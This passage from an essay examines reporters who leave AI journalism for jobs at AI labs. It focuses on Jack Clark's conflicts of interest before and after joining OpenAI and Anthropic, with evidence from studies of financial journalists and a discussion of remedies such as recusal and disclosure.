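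Samples of 17 and 11 can show what kinds of motive and conflict exist, but not how common each one is. Survivorship bias is a problem again, because all eleven Dutch interviewees still worked for ministries, so the study includes no one who hated the job and quit. A spokesperson for an elected government can also argue that the work serves the public. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument about their missions, but they also have investors and products to sell.

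### The job market in 2016 and 2026

TechRadar's *OpenAI's communication chief steps down* reports that OpenAI's communications team has grown from about eight people to more than 50, which is more than the whole company employed in Clark's early days. Fortune puts Anthropic's communications team at about 80. There are many more jobs for writers than there were in 2016, but each is narrower. Clark's first job at OpenAI was broad enough that he could grow into whichever part mattered most.

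A reporter could still join an AI lab in communications and move into policy, but that would be harder now because labs can hire policy specialists directly, and the reporter would be competing with them. In January 2026 OpenAI made Ann O'Leary its vice president of global policy. She is a lawyer with experience in federal, state and local government, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also hired three people for state policy, including Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers.

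Writing a newsletter still helps people move to AI labs. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy on Substack and often criticises both the industry and the government, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a new team on AI policy and the company's internal governance. But Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) notes that he had also been a senior AI adviser at the White House. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show and media business, and praised the hosts' "amazing comms and marketing instincts", which suggests that labs highly value an audience and a talent for promotion.

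Current career advice offers reporters only modest help. Allen and Mande say they made *How to Build a Career in AI Policy*, a podcast episode from the think tank CSIS, because listeners so often asked how to do this. They spend over an hour on Allen's career and general professional advice before they reach tips for getting into AI policy. Clark, who studied English, now advises young people to study philosophy because Anthropic has "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers, but this is not much use to a 35-year-old reporter. University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports his advice and links to the university's philosophy courses.

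Anyone can still adopt the habits he recommended in 2019, reading closely and writing regularly about one narrow subject, at little cost. Editorial jobs at labs and funders are also still open to reporters with enough published work. But few chances remain to join a leading lab while it is small enough to let a generalist try everything. A reporter who wants that would have to look for a new lab, think tank or charity that can't yet be selective in hiring, and would have the same doubts about its funding and direction that Barr had about OpenAI.

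## Independence before and after the move

A reporter who wants a job at an AI lab has a reason to write kindly about it, and readers usually don't know this. After the move, anyone can find out who employs the former reporter. But the former reporter may still be informing the public, as Clark does in Import AI, and may now own shares in a company they write about. Someone could handle one of these conflicts of interest well and the other badly, so each has to be judged on separate evidence.

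### Reporters' ties to the companies they cover

The best statistical evidence on reporters who are still in the newsroom comes from financial news. *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu 2024, Journal of Accounting Research) examines how the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times covered mergers and acquisitions from 1997 to 2016. Xu classed a reporter as a connected journalist if the reporter had written at least two stories about the bidding company alone in the previous year or had attended the same university as its chief executive, or if the reporter and the chief executive followed each other on Twitter.

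Nearly all the ties were of the first kind, which Xu calls a working relationship. Working relationships applied to about 27% of the articles, university ties to about 2%, and Twitter ties to under 1%. Xu's example is a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote more than ten stories about PepsiCo in the year it bid for Quaker Oats, several of which included interviews with its top executives. So the study is mostly about repeated coverage, and Clark would probably have counted as connected to Google just by covering it regularly.

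To measure slant, Xu counted negative words, such as "failure" and "doubtful", from a standard dictionary for financial texts. Both newspapers had covered 651 of the deals, so Xu could compare two articles about the same deal. This addresses the concern that connected reporters get better deals to write about. Reporters with a working relationship used 36.7% fewer negative words. The absolute difference is small, because only about 1.4% of the words in an average article were negative, so a 500-word article would contain four or five negative words instead of seven. The reductions for university and Twitter ties were 19.8% and 58.9%, but these ties were so rare that Xu draws no strong conclusions from them.

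Several of Xu's other results count against the possibility that connected reporters had better sources and knew the deals were better than they looked. Connected reporters used fewer numbers and more words like "may" and "could", which one would not expect from people with better information. When the Wall Street Journal published a connected reporter's article, the bidder's shares did about 1.6 percentage points better over two days than those of other bidders, but the advantage had disappeared after 40 trading days. Connected reporters were also gentler about companies accused of accounting fraud, where there was presumably little good news for them to know about.

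Xu also tried to test whether the ties themselves caused the slant, using cases where a company's only connected reporter left for a better job at another news outlet in the six months before a merger. Someone else then had to cover the merger, for reasons unrelated to the deal. The estimated effect was in the same direction and about a third to two-thirds as large as the original, but the test depends on only ten departures.

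Finally, in a sample of 555 journalists, Xu found that connected journalists were 10.7 percentage points more likely than others to leave journalism for an industry job, and 16.8 points more likely to take a job in an industry where they had ties. The second figure may partly reflect the definition, since a reporter without ties has no connected industry to join.

Xu's study can't show that reporters flatter companies and are rewarded with jobs. Xu measured reporters' ties but did not measure their ambitions or test whether companies hired the reporters who had written most gently about them. A reporter who writes ten stories a year about PepsiCo learns a lot about the food industry and becomes more employable in it, however harsh the stories are. The same reporter needs executives to keep taking calls, which is a reason to write gently even for someone who plans to stay at the newspaper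 until retirement. Xu attributes the slant to this need for access, along with friendship and a shared outlook. Some connected reporters may even have left because slanted work had damaged their reputations. Xu warns that the career results do not show that connections cause journalists to leave.

Journalists describe a pressure that has nothing to do with future jobs. For *Meet the press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and conducted 18 interviews. The journalists believed that their employers judged them mainly on the accuracy, timeliness and depth of their articles, and that holding companies to account was one of the most important aims of financial journalism. But they routinely used private phone calls with company managers as a source, and they often faced a backlash for articles that showed a company in a bad light. Few journalists would admit in a survey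 to softening their stories, but the respondents had no obvious reason to invent the backlash. AI reporters depend on researchers who can choose whose questions to answer, so they probably face the same pressure, whether or not they want a job in AI.

### The question Clark asked Greg Brockman

According to 字母榜, Clark told the music producer Rick Rubin that he interviewed Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, at an AI conference in Canada in 2015. After the interview, he switched off his recorder and asked how he could work for OpenAI. He recalled knowing, as soon as he had asked, that he could no longer be an objective reporter. He then stayed in touch with OpenAI for months.

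The field's main conference was in Montreal that December, the same week OpenAI announced its existence, so the conversation probably happened there. If so, Clark kept covering AI for Bloomberg for about eight months after asking an AI lab for work. That timing would also make it more likely that he had chosen OpenAI before he resigned.

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells journalists in its code of ethics to avoid conflicts of interest, real or perceived, and to disclose the ones they can't avoid. The New York Times warns its staff, in a policy Xu quotes, that personal relationships with sources can turn into favouritism. A reporter can want another job without breaking either rule, since otherwise nobody could leave journalism. But a conflict counts under the Society's code even if it never affects the reporter's work. By that standard, Clark should have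 told an editor about his question to Brockman and let someone else write about OpenAI.

The code is voluntary, and Clark answered to Bloomberg's own rules, so much depends on what he told people there. Going by Barr's account in Business Insider, the news on their walk seems to have surprised him, which suggests Clark had not told him earlier, though he could have told someone else.

At least one of his stories came close to the conflict. Amodei remembers Clark writing about "Concrete problems in AI safety", a paper that came out in June 2016, about six weeks before Clark left Bloomberg. Three of its six authors were at Google, and another, John Schulman, had co-founded OpenAI. Clark was writing about the work of someone he hoped to have as a colleague. This does not show that the story was slanted. It was reasonable for a reporter who covered Google to write about a paper on how AI systems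 might go wrong when half of its authors worked there and only one was at OpenAI.

Testing properly for bias would require comparing Clark's articles on OpenAI and its researchers with what others wrote about the same events, roughly as Xu did for merger reporters. Nobody seems to have done this, or to have accused him of slanting a story in OpenAI's favour. By Clark's own account he had a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that he wrote a biased article or broke Bloomberg's rules. He made his remark about objectivity years later, and he may have meant only that he was no longer neutral about whether AI mattered, which had probably been true for some time.

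### Matthew Wald and the nuclear industry

Clark seems to have escaped the accusation of bias that other reporters have faced. Matthew Wald spent 38 years at the New York Times, where he covered energy and transport from Washington. He took a buyout and then a policy job at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's lobbying group. *Revolving Door* (Tyson, 2015), an article for the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter, which said that public interest activists had had to deal with "Wald's pro-nuclear bias" for years. Asked about this, Wald said, "I guess I will leave that for others to judge."

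This reply doesn't settle the question, but a better one is hard to imagine, since nobody would have given a denial much weight. The new job is weak evidence against Wald. If he had concluded over several decades that nuclear power is safe and useful, that opinion could explain both his coverage and his willingness to work for the industry, without any bargain between them. He also took the buyout before he accepted the job, which helps his case slightly.

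Learning that Wald meant every word would not much reassure a reader who thought his articles were too favourable. Clark could have had the same problem. By August 2016 he believed that AI was more important than anything else, and a reporter who believes this will probably find AI labs more impressive than a reporter who doesn't, even if neither hopes to work at one.

Tyson had also left journalism, to run public affairs at a federal road safety agency. The colleagues he quotes are mostly forgiving. Several say that former reporters make good press officers because they understand deadlines and news. One of them, Mark Schleifstein, thought they would bring their "'bad habits' of journalism integrity" to their new employers. The Dutch and German interview studies only partly support this hopeful view.

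### Clark's stake in Anthropic

Clark now has a financial interest in AI that no newsroom would accept in a reporter. In September 2026, Forbes estimated that he and five other founders each owned about 1.6% of Anthropic and were worth about $15.5 billion apiece, according to 金融界's *Anthropic六创始人登福布斯400富豪榜，人均约155亿美元* (2026). A month later, the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering allowed a better estimate. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the prospectus's ownership table lists 242,271,840 shares for Clark, including some options and stock about to vest, and calculated that this was about 1.4% of the company.

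Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. At that price, Clark's holding was worth about $20.1 billion before the cost of exercising his options. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (CBS News, 2026) gives a similar figure. The prospectus lists all seven founders among the shareholders who might sell, but the selling shareholders offered only about 23.6 million shares in total. Even if all of those had been Clark's, he would have kept more than 90% of his stake. Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of that stake by more than $200 million.

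The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. This reduces what Clark stands to gain personally, but people can want money for a cause as badly as they want it for themselves.

Clark also shares control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company belonging to the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, has the power to choose most of the board, and Anthropic intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". Anthropic evidently accepts that people who don't profit from it should make some of the decisions about it. Clark profits a great deal from Anthropic, and he runs the institute that publishes its research on how AI affects society.

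### Import AI and its readers

Clark's biography on the Import AI website says that he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which suggests that he owns shares in the company, though not how many. But someone who reads the newsletter by email may never visit that page. *Import AI 457*, an issue from 2026, begins with a standard welcome that describes Import AI as a newsletter about AI research and doesn't name Clark's employer.

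Many subscribers will already know that Clark co-founded Anthropic and owns shares in it, but a sentence saying so would be easy to add. It would be most useful next to an item about a competitor's model or a law that Anthropic supports, where readers might want to discount what he writes. It would not help them notice what he had left out. A newsletter that summarises a few papers a week has to omit nearly everything, so Clark could favour Anthropic through his choice of items without writing anything false or realising he was doing it.

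People can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts about how far to trust Clark. Willison, who trusts him because of the newsletter, was responding in March 2025 to Clark's prediction that AI systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability by late 2026 or early 2027. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, was much harsher. In October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his fears for the technology, Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. Clark said he found the attack perplexing.

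If Sacks meant that Clark was only pretending to be afraid, he was probably wrong. In 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, Clark was telling a colleague how much AI mattered, and he has kept making the point when it was not obviously good for business. In May 2026, according to 字母榜, he told a podcast, "I'm scared of the technology that I'm building." Few companies would advertise their product this way, although a maker's fear can also make a product sound powerful, as it did with GPT-2.

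But even if Sacks is wrong about the fear, he could be right about the regulation, because a company with many lawyers can comply with a complicated law more easily than a start-up can. However, Anthropic has taken at least one position that was likely to lose it business. It refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for controlling fully autonomous weapons without enough human supervision. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way, though refusing may also have pleased some customers and staff.

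Willison's method is better because he looked at years of Clark's work instead of guessing at his motives. The newsletter shows that Clark reads the research carefully and explains it well. It is weaker evidence that he is right about what governments should do, where Anthropic's interests matter most. Clark's prediction about Nobel Prize winners is easier to judge because the date he gave has nearly arrived.

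### Recusal, waiting periods, disclosure and limits on equity

The obvious remedy for Clark in 2015 would have been to tell an editor about his conversation with Brockman and leave coverage of OpenAI to a colleague. OpenAI was so small that this would have made little difference to Bloomberg.

Recusal is much harder now that AI labs are among the most important companies a technology reporter covers. A reporter who hopes to join Anthropic probably shouldn't write about OpenAI or Google either, because bad news for them may be good news for Anthropic. Xu's study found that connected reporters were also gentler about other companies whose executives sat on the bidder's board, which is another reason to recuse widely. But an AI reporter who gave up all these companies would have very little left to write about. A reporter who asks an editor for recusal also has to admit wanting to leave, perhaps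 years before any lab makes an offer, and many will keep quiet instead.

A waiting period between leaving a newsroom and joining a lab would make it harder to trade favorable coverage for a job, since the lab might not hold the job open. Governments impose such periods on some officials who leave for industry, but a newspaper has less power over its former staff. California, where Clark worked for Bloomberg and where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a particular employer. A waiting period would also be hard on reporters who had just lost their jobs and needed a salary. Clark's gap between jobs was a couple of months at most, and a longer one would not have changed the articles he had already written.

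Disclosure takes little effort, and readers can reasonably expect it from a former reporter. Before the move, it is useful mainly between a reporter and an editor, because no newspaper will print a note saying that its reporter hopes to work for the subject of the article. The editor would give the story to someone else. After the move, readers can learn from disclosure that they have a reason for doubt, but not how much to doubt. Readers who know that Clark has $20 billion at stake still have to decide whether his summary of a paper is fair.

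Limits on equity go further because they remove part of the motive. A lab could pay the people who study or explain its products entirely in cash, or an employee could refuse the shares. The case for such limits is that people are bad at noticing how money affects their judgement, so an employee who says they never think about the shares may be sincere and still biased.

One argument against going without equity is that shares can pay for a lot of charity. Another is that an employee without equity still has a salary and a prestigious job to protect, and a circle of friends who mostly believe in the company. These pressures may distort someone's opinions more than shares do. Shares can even help an employee argue for a safety measure that will cost the company money, because colleagues may listen more closely if they know the speaker will lose money too.

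Clark could reduce his conflict of interest only by giving up or donating most of his founder's stake, and he would still share control of the company. A reporter who joined a lab's editorial team could more easily forgo shares, because the advertised salaries alone are far above newsroom pay.
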